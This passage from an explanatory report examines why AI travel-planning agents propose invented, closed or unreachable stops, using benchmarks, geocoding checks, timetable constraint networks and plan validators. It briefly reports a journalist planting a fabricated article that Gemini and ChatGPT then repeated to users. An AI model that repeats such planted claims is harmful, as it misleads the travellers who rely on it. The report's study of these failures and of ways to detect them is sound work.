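*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the most useful recent test for impossible stops. It requires a schedule that accounts for every minute, from the inbound train to the taxi back to the station. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, with an average of 7,708 database records per task.

A program applies 21 checks, grouped into eight dimensions. Some test whether hotels, attractions, restaurants and trains are in the database. Others test whether visits fall within opening hours and avoid closing days, whether activities overlap, and whether the time allowed for each transfer is reasonable. These checks cover three of the four kinds of impossible stop. They catch a wrong location only if it makes a transfer time unreasonable. The tasks also contain traps that the request doesn't mention, such as a major attraction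 that closes on the obvious day to visit, or a flight with fewer seats left than there are travellers.

In January 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2 on its high reasoning setting, got 35.0% of travel plans fully correct. Without reasoning, it got 0.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 6.7% without reasoning to 22.7% with it. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per task, while the earlier agent looked up fewer than one flight per week-long trip. Qwen (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% in the leaderboard's March update. The update's corrections affected only a separate set of shopping tasks, so the January and March travel scores should be comparable.

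Zhang and colleagues also annotated 80 failed travel runs by Claude Opus 4.5. They counted 101 errors where the plan did not fit together as a whole and 86 where it conflicted with unstated facts about the world; a single run could contain several errors. Some familiar errors reappeared, including transfers the agent never looked up and figures it retrieved correctly but miscopied, such as a ¥100 price that became ¥150. The headline results do not include a separate rate for invented places.

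*TREK*, published in July 2026, includes 533 solvable tasks, and GPT-5.6 produced a fully feasible plan for 46.2% of them. Its plans were free of hallucination on 94.9% of these tasks and physically possible on 86.3%. Most of the failures came from not meeting all of the traveller's stated and implied needs, which the model did on only 50.7% of the tasks. It also correctly refused 97.0% of impossible requests.

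The best model in that test included something invented in about one plan in 20, and about one in seven of its plans could not be carried out. This is a great improvement on 2024 for a reader worried about phantom hotels, but it doesn't extend to every model. The median model in *TREK* produced a feasible plan on 6.6% of tasks, and the weakest on none.

Newer models have scored much higher on DeepPlanning, without an added solver. GPT-5 got 18.9% of travel plans fully right, GPT-5.2 got 35.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 61.5%. These scores make it hard to accept, as a general claim, the conclusion in *TravelEval* (2026) that newer models bring diminishing returns. *TravelEval* reports that GPT-5 improved only marginally on GPT-4o on certain measures, but it treats GPT-5 as the latest generation, so its comparison ends before most of the rise on DeepPlanning.

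Planning group trips remains very hard for agents. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), where an agent has to find out and reconcile the travelers' wishes, no model's plans were valid more than 12% of the time. However, a model judge that rated how GPT-5.1 handled the process gave it 85.2%.

When planning for a single user, the strongest reasoning models no longer fail almost every time, as models did in 2024. Many weaker models still do, and so do most models when they don't reason first. TravelPlanner's 0.6% and DeepPlanning's 61.5% aren't directly comparable, because the requests, rules and databases all differ. But DeepPlanning checks much finer detail than TravelPlanner did, so easier tests are unlikely to explain the progress. GPT-5.6 is a generation older than the GPT-6 Luna in the LimoBench map test, and newer models may well have changed the figures again.

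### Thirty stops at 98% each

A model can be right about nearly every stop and still produce a bad tour. Suppose that each stop in a list of 30 is right with probability 0.98, and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole list is right is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

On average, such a list contains only 0.6 wrong stops, yet 45% of lists contain at least one. If each of the 29 journeys between stops also has a 98% chance of being feasible, the whole plan is feasible with probability 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%. To have a 90% chance of getting all 30 stops right, the agent would need to get each stop right with probability 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.9965, which is about one error in 285 stops.

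The 0.98 is illustrative, and independence is a convenient assumption that does not hold for real agents. At 98% per-stop accuracy, the share of 30-stop tours without errors depends on how the errors are distributed. If 2% of tours are wrong at every stop and the rest are perfect, 98% of tours are right. If no tour has more than one error, 30 × 0.02 = 60% of tours contain an error and 40% are right.

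Many causes produce more than one error. An agent that searches for the wrong year gets every flight wrong, and mapping code that swaps latitude and longitude misplaces every marker. A visit that runs an hour late can also make the next one late. Zhang and colleagues found that small mistakes spread across days in this way, and that scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven.

Their scores also allow a rough check of whether failures are independent, though across types of rule instead of stops. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of the eight dimensions and met all the user's wishes in 83.3% of tasks. If failures were independent, at most 0.885⁸ × 0.833 ≈ 31% of its plans would be fully correct. (This is an upper bound because, for a given average, the product is largest when all eight rates are equal.) The actual figure was 35.0%, so independence is a reasonable approximation for these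 types of rule.

The independence assumption fits Claude Opus 4.6 badly. That model's averages were slightly lower, at 86.1% and 80.3%, so if its mistakes were independent, no more than 24% of its plans would be fully correct. The leaderboard reports 61.5%. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer plans, either because some requests were much harder than others or because one fault caused several checks to fail. The totals don't show which, but they do show that an average score per rule is a poor guide to how many plans a traveller could use.

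### What a pass is worth

A closed database makes plans easy to check because its entries are treated as true, but those entries can be wrong. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that TravelPlanner assigns accommodation in New York to 312 different cities. An agent could therefore book a traveller in another state into a room in New York and pass the rule that everything must be in the current city. Some answers that the benchmark counts as correct contain what this report calls impossible stops. Conversely, an agent that recommends a real restaurant missing from the database fails for inventing it.

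TravelPlanner's successors also have imperfect data. TripCraft reuses TravelPlanner's flights with the dates moved to November 2024, and fills some missing entries with default values. TravelBench stores about 200,000 real replies from its tools, but an agent's request often doesn't match any of them exactly. In GPT-5.1's conversations, only 23% of tool calls matched a stored reply. For the rest, another language model made up a reply from similar examples.

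Cheng and colleagues reran the test with live tools, and the overall scores changed by no more than about 0.3 points. This suggests that the simulated replies are reasonable practice material, but it doesn't show that the places in them exist. An agent that faithfully repeats a hotel from a simulated reply meets the judge's criteria even if the hotel doesn't exist.

Even DeepPlanning's careful timetable omits some real-world constraints. In its sample itinerary, a family trip to Nanjing, a taxi leaves the station at 07:44 and covers 8.3 km in 12 minutes, and the travellers check into their hotel at 07:56, when a room may not be ready. The program can't flag either step because the database holds only one driving time for each route, whatever the hour, and no check-in times.

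Some failures would do a traveller no harm. The instructions in DeepPlanning require exact names, so "Temple of Heaven" is wrong if the tool returned "Temple of Heaven Park". A plan also loses points for repeating a type of restaurant. The scores don't show how many of the failed plans a person could have followed without trouble.

All of this makes it hard to apply the benchmark numbers to the open web. Benchmark agents get clean, consistent records, while an agent like the one in OpenAI's demonstration has to deal with outdated opening hours, closed venues that still have websites, and several towns with the same name. But it can also check a second source, and it isn't marked wrong for choosing a good café that is missing from a benchmark's data. Real use is probably harder for an agent that accepts the first page it finds, but the benchmarks don't measure how much harder.

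*Trip+* (2026) tests conversations in which users change their minds. It finds that models often lose track of earlier wishes and misjudge whether to plan, ask a question or report that the trip is impossible. Even feasible plans frequently missed what the user wanted. A simulated user gave the best-rated model, GPT-5.4, a score of only 0.52 out of 1.

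## Checking that each stop exists and is in the right place

A benchmark program can check a plan against the same closed set of records that the agent used. A checker working on the open web has no complete list of real places, so it must rely on the best records available, usually from a commercial map service or from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. With these records, a checker can catch most invented or misplaced stops, but it can easily misread them.

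### Looking up a single stop

Suppose a plan sends a traveller to a game at Minute Maid Park in Houston. A checker can test that stop in five steps:

1. Search a place database for the name, together with the city and country.
2. Compare the name, type and address in the record with those in the plan.
3. Save the record's identifier, so that later steps refer to the same place.
4. Compare the record's coordinates with the ones in the plan or on its map.
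5. Confirm that the place is open, and in use for the planned purpose, on the planned date.

The name comparison needs some tolerance. Houston's ballpark became Daikin Park in January 2025, but its address, 501 Crawford Street, did not change. A checker that requires an exact match would reject the old name, even though it would still lead the traveller to the right place. The checker can accept a former name if the place type and address match.

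Google's *Grounding AI agents with real-world geospatial context using Maps Grounding Lite MCP* includes instructions for a sample travel agent that cover most of these steps. The agent must look up every destination, its opening hours and its exact address, and add a city to vague queries, so "seafood lunch" becomes "seafood lunch in Sydney, Australia". Google also recommends writing "Paris, France" to avoid confusion with Paris, Texas.

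Google's place ID is a string of characters that identifies one business, landmark, park or intersection. According to Google, the same place can have several IDs, and an ID can change over time. Two different IDs may therefore refer to the same place, and the IDs in a plan saved months ago need to be looked up again.

The sample instructions also forbid the model to make up place IDs. The model may still do so, but a few lines of code can reject any ID that the search tool did not return.

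### Testing the coordinates

To compare two sets of coordinates, a checker needs the great-circle distance, which is the length of the shortest path between two points along the Earth's surface. For latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, the haversine formula gives it in two steps:

a = sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2)

d = 2R × arcsin(√a)

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, and the arcsine has to be in radians. The formula treats the Earth as a perfect sphere, which can make the result wrong by about half a percent.

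One wrong digit moved the Houston marker from latitude 29.76 to 25.76. The longitude did not change, so the second term of a is zero. The latitudes differ by 4 degrees, so a = sin²(2°) ≈ 0.00122 and the distance d ≈ 445 km.

Simpler tests may catch the error before the checker has to calculate a distance. The table applies four tests to the correct point and three wrong ones.

| Coordinates | Possible values? | In a rectangle around the contiguous US? | On US land? | Distance from listed address |
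|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29.76, −95.36 (correct) | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 0 km |
| 29.76, 95.36 (lost minus sign) | Yes | No | No | 13,300 km |
| 25.76, −95.36 (wrong digit in latitude) | Yes | Yes | No | 445 km |
| 29.76, −96.36 (wrong digit in longitude) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97 km |

The rectangle runs from about 24.5° to 49.4° north and from about 66.9° to 124.8° west. It has to reach that far south to include the Florida Keys, so it also covers a large part of the Gulf of Mexico. Any of nine wrong digits would put the Houston marker in the Gulf, but the check catches only the four that move it furthest south, outside the rectangle.

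A land-boundary test uses the actual outline of the country. The program draws a line from the point in any direction and counts how many times it crosses the outline. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. With an accurate coastline, this test rejects all nine misplaced markers.

Coastlines in boundary files are not always accurate, though. Some files include coastal waters, so they could treat the nearest of the nine markers, at latitude 28.76 and only about 15 km off the Texas coast, as being on land. A file with a simplified coastline could place San Francisco's waterfront ballpark in the bay. Ferry trips and whale-watching tours need an exemption because the traveller is supposed to be at sea.

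The last wrong point is in rural Texas, inside both the rectangle and the land boundary, so only its distance from the listed address reveals the error. The checker must take that address from the database, because if the agent's text supplies both the address and the coordinates, they may share the same mistake and the checker would miss it.

The checker also needs a limit on how far a marker can be from the stop's actual location. For a ballpark, which is a few hundred metres across, 1 km seems reasonable, while a national park would need a much larger limit. A marker within the limit can still be on the wrong place. In 2020 the Texas Rangers moved from Globe Life Park to Globe Life Field, about half a kilometre away in Arlington. A marker on the old stadium would pass a 1 km test, so the checker also has to compare names and identifiers.

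If the map in OpenAI's demonstration came from coordinates, a land-boundary test would have rejected the stop in the Gulf.

### Real ballparks with no home game

In October 2024, Hurricane Milton tore most of the roof off Tropicana Field in St. Petersburg, so the Tampa Bay Rays played their 2025 home games at George M. Steinbrenner Field in Tampa, about 28 km away. The Athletics left Oakland after the 2024 season and played their 2025 home games at Sutter Health Park in West Sacramento, about 110 km from the Oakland Coliseum.

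A model trained mostly on older text would tend to list the two old ballparks. Both would pass the first four steps of the check, because they exist, are stadiums, and can have the correct addresses and coordinates. The error only appears when the checker looks for a home game there on the planned date. It is unclear whether the tour in OpenAI's July 2025 video included either ballpark.

A label such as "open" would not have been enough either, because the Coliseum hosted professional soccer in 2025 and a correct record could describe it as an operating stadium.

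The league's schedule is the right source if the checker reads each game's venue instead of inferring it from the club. A program that places every Rays home game at Tropicana Field would approve the wrong stop for the whole of 2025. Inferring the venue can fail even for a club that hasn't moved. The Chicago Cubs were officially the home team for their first two games of 2025, but played them in Tokyo.

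Museums and restaurants need a similar check against their opening hours. Place databases usually list regular weekly hours, which can rule out a Monday visit to a museum that closes on Mondays but may not show closures for private events or public holidays. For an important stop, the venue's own calendar is a better source.

Chatbots have sometimes suggested places before checking that they exist or are open. In TVREV's *If You Knew It Was Closed Why Did You Suggest I Go*, the media analyst Alan Wolk describes using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok during three weeks abroad, apparently in autumn 2025. They recommended restaurants that didn't exist and museums that were closed. They often suggested a place and only then asked whether he wanted to check if it was open, even though he had written "today" in the request. One person's trip isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and all four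 products have changed since. A simple remedy is to have a program check every stop before the user sees the plan.

### Misses and false alarms

Search software is designed to tolerate misspellings, so it can return a result for a place that doesn't exist. Google's *Address validation vs geocoding* gives the example of a made-up address, "123 Example Street, Chicago, 60007, USA". The geocoder can't find the street, so it returns the place ID for the postal code 60007. A checker that only tests whether the geocoder returned something would record the address as real. The boundary tests would not catch the error, because the result is on land and in the right country.

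The response does include a warning, a "partial_match" field set to "true". According to Google, this means the result matches only part of the requested address. A spelling mistake can also trigger it, so the field does not prove that the address is invented. For instance, a request for "Hillpar St, Bristol" gets partial matches for both Henry Street and Henrietta Street.

At other times the geocoder returns nothing. According to Google's geocoding FAQ, *地理编码常见问题解答*, misspelled and nonexistent addresses both tend to produce no results, which Google prefers to returning a partial match. A checker therefore has to treat a partial match as unresolved and, when the response is empty, search again under another spelling.

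Databases also go out of date. *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google Maps users suggested 80 million updates to opening hours, contact details and similar information in 2025. Google also blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Maps Blocked 292 Million Reviews & Removed 13 Million Fake Profiles* (2026). These totals show how much correction the map needs, but they don't measure the share of current listings that are wrong.

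Fake listings are an old problem. Google (2017) described how it mailed a postcard to the address of each new business to confirm that the location existed, and how people evaded this check. About one in ten of the fake listings belonged to real businesses, such as hotels and restaurants, that someone else had claimed to collect referral fees. A traveller who booked through one of these could still have had a normal stay, so a fake listing does not always mean an impossible stop.

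The Shed at Dulwich was a more complete fake. Morris (2017) describes how the writer Oobah Butler registered the garden building he lived in as a restaurant on TripAdvisor and got it to the top of the London rankings. He listed it as appointment-only and gave no street address. A checker would have had no reason to doubt it from the ratings, but the check would have stopped at the second step because there was no address.

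Checks can also wrongly reject real stops. A new restaurant may be missing from the database for weeks, and a trailhead may never have had a street address. In July 2026, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, showed a false closing date of 31 July for Anna Mae's Bakery, and the bakery had to deny that it was closing, PPC Land reported. An agent that relied on that summary would have removed the bakery from any plan for August.

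Because most stops are right, even a fairly accurate checker can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of stops are wrong, and that a checker flags 90% of the wrong stops and 3% of the right ones. In 1,000 stops, it flags 18 of the 20 wrong ones and about 29 of the 980 right ones, so only 38% of the stops it flags are wrong. On a tour of 30 correct stops, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. Since false alarms can be this common, there is good reason to look up a flagged stop a second time before deleting it.

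### The Weldborough hot springs

An obvious second lookup is a web search for the place's name, but the results can include pages about places that don't exist. In July 2025, the Australian travel company Tasmania Tours published an article on its website about the seven best hot springs in Tasmania. One was Weldborough Hot Springs, supposedly a favourite among hikers in the forests of the north-east. Weldborough is a real village, but it has no hot springs.

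People went looking for the springs. Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel, told CNN that the first calls came in September. *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs* (Ralphs, 2026) reports that she was soon getting about five calls a day, and that at least two or three people were turning up at the hotel. *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring* (Saueurs, 2026) describes a group of 24 drivers from the mainland who made a detour to find the springs. The nearby Weld River is so cold that people who look for sapphires in it wear wetsuits.

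The company's owner said an outside marketing firm had used AI to write the material. He normally reviewed each post, but this one went up while he was abroad. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1409* calls the article "purportedly" AI-generated, though the owner blamed "our AI".

An agent that checked the springs by searching the web would have found this article while it was online. The article was on a real tour company's site, and its list included the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs in the south of the island. Requiring two sources would help only if the second didn't copy the first. By early 2026, the same search would also have found news reports that the springs didn't exist, so the result depended on when the agent searched.

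A place database would probably have done better, but only with a careful comparison. The names "Weldborough Hot Springs" and "Weldborough Hotel" share their first 15 characters, and 8 single-character changes turn one into the other. Search software that compares spelling could plausibly return the hotel as the nearest match. The hotel would also pass the distance test, because it is in the village and the article put the springs nearby. Comparing the place types would reveal the error, because the record is for a hotel and the planned stop is a hot spring.

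Confirmation from an attraction's operator is stronger evidence than another travel article. The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service's *Cave tours in Newdegate Cave, Hastings Caves State Reserve* gives practical details for the real springs, including that visitors don't need to book the thermal pool. No such page exists for Weldborough. But an official page may not show whether a visit is possible on a given day. In June 2026, the Premier of Tasmania (2026) announced a search for a new operator for the Hastings site, so a traveller planning to swim there should confirm that the pool is open.

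The Weldborough page misled people directly, but assistants with web search can also be misled by such pages. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a BBC journalist who spent 20 minutes in February 2026 writing a false article about hot-dog-eating technology reporters, citing a nonexistent championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating claims from the article, while Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classes this as an actual incident because the systems had already repeated the claims to users.

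The journalist had chosen a subject nobody else had written about, which made the trick easier. A false page about Fenway Park would have to compete with thousands of accurate ones. The least famous stops on an itinerary are therefore the most vulnerable to false pages, and a model's own knowledge of them is also the weakest.

A company's legal existence is poor evidence that its premises exist. ProPublica looked into Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a registered company whose entire website appears to be fictional. Google's AI Overview described it as a notable recipient of an industry award. A checker that consulted only a company register would also have accepted the name.

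Videos can mislead in the same way. Which? describes an elderly couple who travelled more than 200 miles to ride the Kuak Skyride, a cable car that existed only in an AI-generated video showing crowds and a reporter.

In all these cases the false information came from web pages or video. No reported case seems to involve an agent copying a fake map listing into an itinerary. Search Engine Roundtable reports that 13 million fake business profiles were removed, so agents probably had many chances to do this, but most of those profiles may have been for shops or tradespeople that no traveller would visit.

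### Map services as agent tools

Map companies now offer their databases to agents directly. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* describes six tools that work through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software. They search for places, search along a route, calculate routes, look up the weather, and turn names or map links into place IDs. A place search returns IDs, coordinates, links and a written summary. The summary is AI-generated, so a checker should take its facts from the other fields.

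The tool that turns names into IDs is the most convenient for checking a finished plan. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* says it accepts up to 20 names per call, so 29 ballparks take two calls, which are free. According to Google's *Method*, the reference page for this function, the tool lists failed names separately with a reason for each, so they are hard to miss. A full place search costs $7 per 1,000 requests after the first 10,000 each month. At that rate, searching for all 29 ballparks would cost about 20 cents, so price can hardly explain why a plan wasn't checked.

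Google warns that the model's final response might not match the information its tools returned, and advises developers to verify the result. The model may miscopy an address or add a stop it never looked up. Ordinary code can compare the finished plan with the stored tool results and flag any stop without a matching record.

A developer can also keep coordinates out of the model's text altogether. Gemini's built-in map feature returns an ID, a title, some text and a link for each place, but no coordinates, according to the *GoogleMapsGroundingChunk interface* from Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. Firebase's sample code (2026) uses the ID to fetch the location from the map database and passes it directly to the function that draws the marker, so the model cannot alter the coordinates.

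A tutorial from Mapbox, a rival map company, takes a riskier approach by having the model write the coordinates itself, in the standard GeoJSON format, for a web page to draw. The page's code checks that there is something to draw, but not that the points match real places. The map then zooms to fit every marker, so a ballpark misplaced in Tibet would be an obvious error, shrinking the United States to a corner of the map, but one misplaced in the Gulf would barely change the view. The tutorial is a one-hour exercise for beginners, and a commercial product may well add further checks.

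Google's sample travel agent ends each itinerary with a link to directions, which the model builds from the stops' names and addresses, without their place IDs. When the traveller opens the link, Google Maps has to match the names to places again, and it could choose a different branch of a café from the one the agent checked.

Ordinary users now get some of this data without setting anything up. Gemini has shown photographs, ratings and practical details from Google Maps since December 2025, according to PPC Land. But even Google's built-in map feature queries the map only when the model triggers it.

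Independent tests of these features are scarce. In BGR's review of maps in ChatGPT, the reviewer used GPT-4.5 and got an interactive map of museums around Annecy in France, but then couldn't make the feature work again. The review appears to date from spring 2025, before the stadium demonstration, so it is too old to be a guide to current products.

The LimoBench map test by Choudhary and colleagues is more recent and more informative, although they built the best-performing toolset themselves. In that test, GPT-6 Luna chose the wrong Starbucks, a mistake that is hard to catch automatically. The branch exists, its coordinates match its address, and it is probably open, so a checker can catch the mistake only by comparing the branch with the user's request.

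## Checking that the route and timetable can be carried out

A checker has to test stops in pairs, and sometimes the whole timetable together, because looking up stops one at a time can't show whether a traveller can get from each one to the next.

### The test for two stops in a row

Once the traveller's rest is included, the timing rule for consecutive stops becomes

start of the next stop ≥ end of the previous stop + travel time + required rest

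The left side minus the right side is the slack, or time to spare. If it is negative, the traveller arrives late by that amount.

Two baseball games from August 2026 show how this works. WTOP's *2026 Boston Red Sox Schedule* (2026) lists a Boston home game at 7:10 p.m. on 5 August, and its *2026 cincinnati reds schedule* (2026) lists a Cincinnati home game at 12:40 p.m. the next day. Schedules don't include end times, so the checker has to assume a length for the first game. Boston's home game on the evening of 4 August lasted 2 hours 40 minutes, according to ESPN's *Chicago White Sox @ Boston Red Sox* (2026). If the game on 5 August took as long, it ended at 9:50 p.m., which left 14 hours 50 minutes to reach Cincinnati.

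The drive is 842 miles and takes about 15 hours 11 minutes, according to Rome2Rio's *There are 10 ways to get from Boston to Cincinnati*. A fan who left at the final out and never stopped would arrive 21 minutes after the next game started. With 8 hours of rest on the way, the fan would arrive 8 hours 21 minutes late, long after the game had ended.

The table applies the same test to other dates, again assuming that games last 2 hours 40 minutes. For the return direction, it uses the travel time of 15 hours 12 minutes from Rome2Rio's *There are 10 ways to get from Cincinnati to Boston*.

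| Games | Time between them | Slack with no rest | Slack with 8 hours' rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston 5 August, Cincinnati 6 August | 14 h 50 min | −21 min | −8 h 21 min |
| Boston 19 August, Cincinnati 20 August | 17 h 50 min | 2 h 39 min | −5 h 21 min |
| Boston 2 September, Cincinnati 4 September | 47 h 20 min | 32 h 9 min | 24 h 9 min |
| Cincinnati 6 August, Boston 7 August | 27 h 50 min | 12 h 38 min | 4 h 38 min |

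The last row starts with the Cincinnati game that the fan in the first row would miss. Visiting Cincinnati first makes the trip feasible, even with a night's sleep. A failed leg is therefore evidence only against that order on those dates, and the two ballparks may still fit in the same week.

All the times have to be in the same time zone. Boston and Cincinnati both use Eastern Time, but many legs of a ballpark tour cross time zones. WTOP evidently converts every game to Eastern Time, since it lists the Red Sox game in Seattle on 19 June at 10:10 p.m., which is 7:10 p.m. in Seattle. ESPN's British site lists the Boston game of 4 August at 12:10 a.m. on 5 August. An agent that read either time as local would be off by hours, and with the ESPN listing it would also get the date wrong.

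Flying changes the result. The travel site 1map lists the journey from Boston to Cincinnati by plane as taking around 4 hours 20 minutes. That would leave 2 hours 30 minutes of slack on the first leg in the table, even after 8 hours' rest. But planes leave only at set times, so the checker can't rely on a typical journey time and has to use the arrival time of the first flight the fan can catch. If the fan is ready at 6 a.m. and the next flight with a free seat lands at 1 p.m., the plan fails however short the flight is.

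### Times as points in a network

Games start at fixed times, so testing each pair in turn catches most timing faults in a ballpark tour. Sightseeing is more flexible, and there every pair can pass although the day as a whole is impossible. Suppose a traveller has a ticket for a 4:10 p.m. game and wants to do three things first:

- visit a museum for three hours, starting at 10:30 a.m. or later
- have an hour's lunch, starting between noon and 2 p.m.
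- take a two-hour boat tour, starting between 1 p.m. and 3 p.m.

Each trip between stops takes 15 minutes, except the last one, to the ballpark, which takes 30. Lunch can follow the museum at 1:45 p.m., the boat tour can follow a noon lunch, and the game can follow a 1 p.m. boat tour. But these start times conflict. Because the museum visit comes first, lunch can't start until 1:45 p.m. and the boat tour can't start until 3 p.m., so the traveller reaches the ballpark at 5:30 p.m., 80 minutes late.

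A checker can find stops that can't be reached in time by calculating the earliest possible arrival time at each stop in order. This method is unreliable when the plan also sets a maximum time between two events. For example, if a hire car is due back within 24 hours of pickup, it may be better to collect it later than the earliest possible time.

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out a method that handles both kinds of limit. They treat each event, such as an arrival or departure, as a point in time. In what they call a simple temporal problem, each constraint keeps the difference between two points within a single range:

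a ≤ Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b

The checker splits the range into two upper limits, Xⱼ − Xᵢ ≤ b and Xᵢ − Xⱼ ≤ −a, and represents each as an arrow. The first runs from i to j with weight b, and the second from j to i with weight −a. The resulting diagram is a simple temporal network. A timetable is possible if and only if the network has no negative cycle, which is a loop of arrows whose weights add up to less than zero. Dechter and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work.

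The leg from Boston on 5 August to Cincinnati on 6 August forms such a cycle because the games start 17 hours 30 minutes apart, while the drive and 8 hours' rest take 23 hours 11 minutes.

| Arrow | Weight in minutes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start in Boston → arrival in Cincinnati | 1,050 | The fan arrives at most 17 h 30 min after the Boston game starts |
| Arrival in Cincinnati → end in Boston | −1,391 | The Boston game ends at least 23 h 11 min before the fan arrives |
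| End in Boston → start in Boston | −160 | The Boston game starts at least 2 h 40 min before it ends |

The weights add up to −501 minutes, or −8 hours 21 minutes, the same shortfall as before. The sum is a proof because the three limits, written as inequalities, are

(arrival − start) + (end − arrival) + (start − end) ≤ −501

Everything on the left cancels, which leaves 0 ≤ −501, so no choice of times can satisfy all the constraints. The constraints in the cycle are the ones that clash. Rest accounts for 480 of the 501 minutes, so a fan who didn't sleep at all would still be 21 minutes late.

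If there is no negative cycle, the same calculation gives the earliest and latest possible time for every event. For the trip from Cincinnati on 6 August to Boston on 7 August, the fan can leave Cincinnati at any time from 3:20 p.m. to 7:58 p.m.

The method also works when two people's plans depend on each other. In an example from Dechter and colleagues, John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20, and Fred reaches work between 8:00 and 8:10. John reaches his own workplace 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. These times rule out the possibility that John took a bus, which needs at least an hour, and Fred came by carpool, which needs at least 40 minutes. John would arrive at 8:10 at the earliest, so Fred would have left no earlier than 7:50 and arrived no earlier than 8:30. This contradiction appears in the network as a negative cycle. Planning for two friends to meet at a ballpark from different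 cities is the same kind of problem.

A standard shortest-path algorithm finds negative cycles in a number of steps proportional to n³, where n is the number of points. A tour with 30 stops has 61 points: 30 start times, 30 end times and one reference time. The algorithm therefore needs about 61³ ≈ 227,000 updates, which an ordinary laptop can do in a fraction of a second.

### Replaying the plan action by action

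A plan can allow enough time for every journey and still be impossible. For example, a traveler who flies from Boston to Cincinnati can't drive their own car out of Cincinnati, because it is still in Boston. TravelPlanner has a rule against combining flights with self-driving, but a checker can catch such faults more generally by tracking where each person and vehicle is.

Plan validators check that a route and timetable can be carried out. They come from classical planning, a branch of AI in which programs search for a sequence of formally defined actions that leads to a goal. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a validator of the same name that they first built for a competition between planning programs, where it checked several thousand plans.

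VAL takes the plan and a description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions, written in a formal planning language called PDDL. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. VAL goes through the plan's actions in time order, checking each action's preconditions against the current state and then applying its effects to update that state. The plan is valid if every action can be carried out and the final state meets the goal.

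The table traces an invented trip built around three real games. A fan starts in Boston with a car and wants to see one game each in Boston, Cincinnati and Baltimore.

| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the game in Boston, 2 September, 4:10 p.m. | Fan in Boston with a ticket by 4:10 p.m. | First game seen; fan and car in Boston |
| Fly to Cincinnati, 3 September | Fan in Boston with a seat booked | Fan in Cincinnati; car in Boston |
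| Watch the game in Cincinnati, 4 September, 6:10 p.m. | Fan in Cincinnati with a ticket by 6:10 p.m. | Second game seen; car still in Boston |
| Drive own car to Baltimore for the game on 5 September | Fan and car in the same city | Fails, because the car is in Boston |

The distance from Cincinnati to Baltimore doesn't matter here, since the last action would fail even if the cities were an hour apart.

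VAL also tests conditions that must hold throughout an action. Howey and colleagues applied it to plans for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from solar power while its instruments drew power. The charge could fall below the permitted minimum partway through an activity and then recover, so checking only at the start and end would have missed the problem. VAL calculates how the charge changes over time and whether it ever crosses the limit. An electric car trip to Cincinnati needs the same check, because a plan could show the car leaving Boston full and arriving half full after a long charging stop, even though the battery would have run out before the car reached the charger.

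VAL can also report which condition failed, in this case that the car has to be in Cincinnati, but somebody still has to work out how to correct the plan. VAL checks the plan only against the PDDL description, so if the definition of the "drive" action left out the requirement for a car in the same city, the trip in the table would pass.

### Checking a tour and finding one

All these tests start with a finished plan. Checking a round trip of 30 ballparks takes 30 lookups and 30 journey calculations. Finding a good round trip is a far larger task, because there are

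29!/2 ≈ 4.4 × 10³⁰

possible orders. (The division by two treats a loop and its reverse as the same route.) A computer that tried a billion orders a second would need about 140 trillion years.

This count ignores the dates. With a game schedule, a loop and its reverse are different tours, as in the Boston and Cincinnati example. The fan also has to choose a date for each ballpark. Boston and Cincinnati each had 13 home games scheduled in August 2026, so these two ballparks alone allow 13 × 13 = 169 combinations of dates.

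In a temporal network, a choice of dates gives a constraint several separate ranges instead of one. Dechter and colleagues prove that testing such a network is NP-hard, even with at most two ranges per constraint, so no known method is fast in every case. The obvious approach is to pick one range for each constraint, run the simple test, and repeat for every combination. With 13 dates for each of 30 ballparks, there would be about 2.6 × 10³³ combinations.

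Solvers can do much better than checking tours one at a time because they rule out huge groups of them at once. According to a University of Waterloo page, a baseball fan found the optimal route through all 30 ballparks with Concorde, a program that finds the shortest tour of a set of places. That route doesn't account for the game schedule.

Rob Pratt, who works on optimization at the software company SAS, added the schedule in the company's *The traveling baseball fan problem* (2015). The fan has to see one game at each of the 30 ballparks, in the shortest time from the start of the first game to the end of the last. Pratt and two colleagues first gave the solver a yes-or-no choice for each of the season's 2,430 games and barred it from choosing both games in any pair that clashed. After an hour, the solver was still far from proving its answer was the best.

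They then drew a network with a point for each game and an arrow from one game to another if the fan could attend both. This applied the test for two stops in a row to at most about 5.9 million ordered pairs of games. In less than an hour, the solver found the quickest path along the arrows that visited every ballpark once. When the team split the season into 179 overlapping periods and solved them in parallel, the whole calculation took six minutes. The best tour for 2015 lasted 24.8 days, and the solver proved that no shorter one met the constraints.

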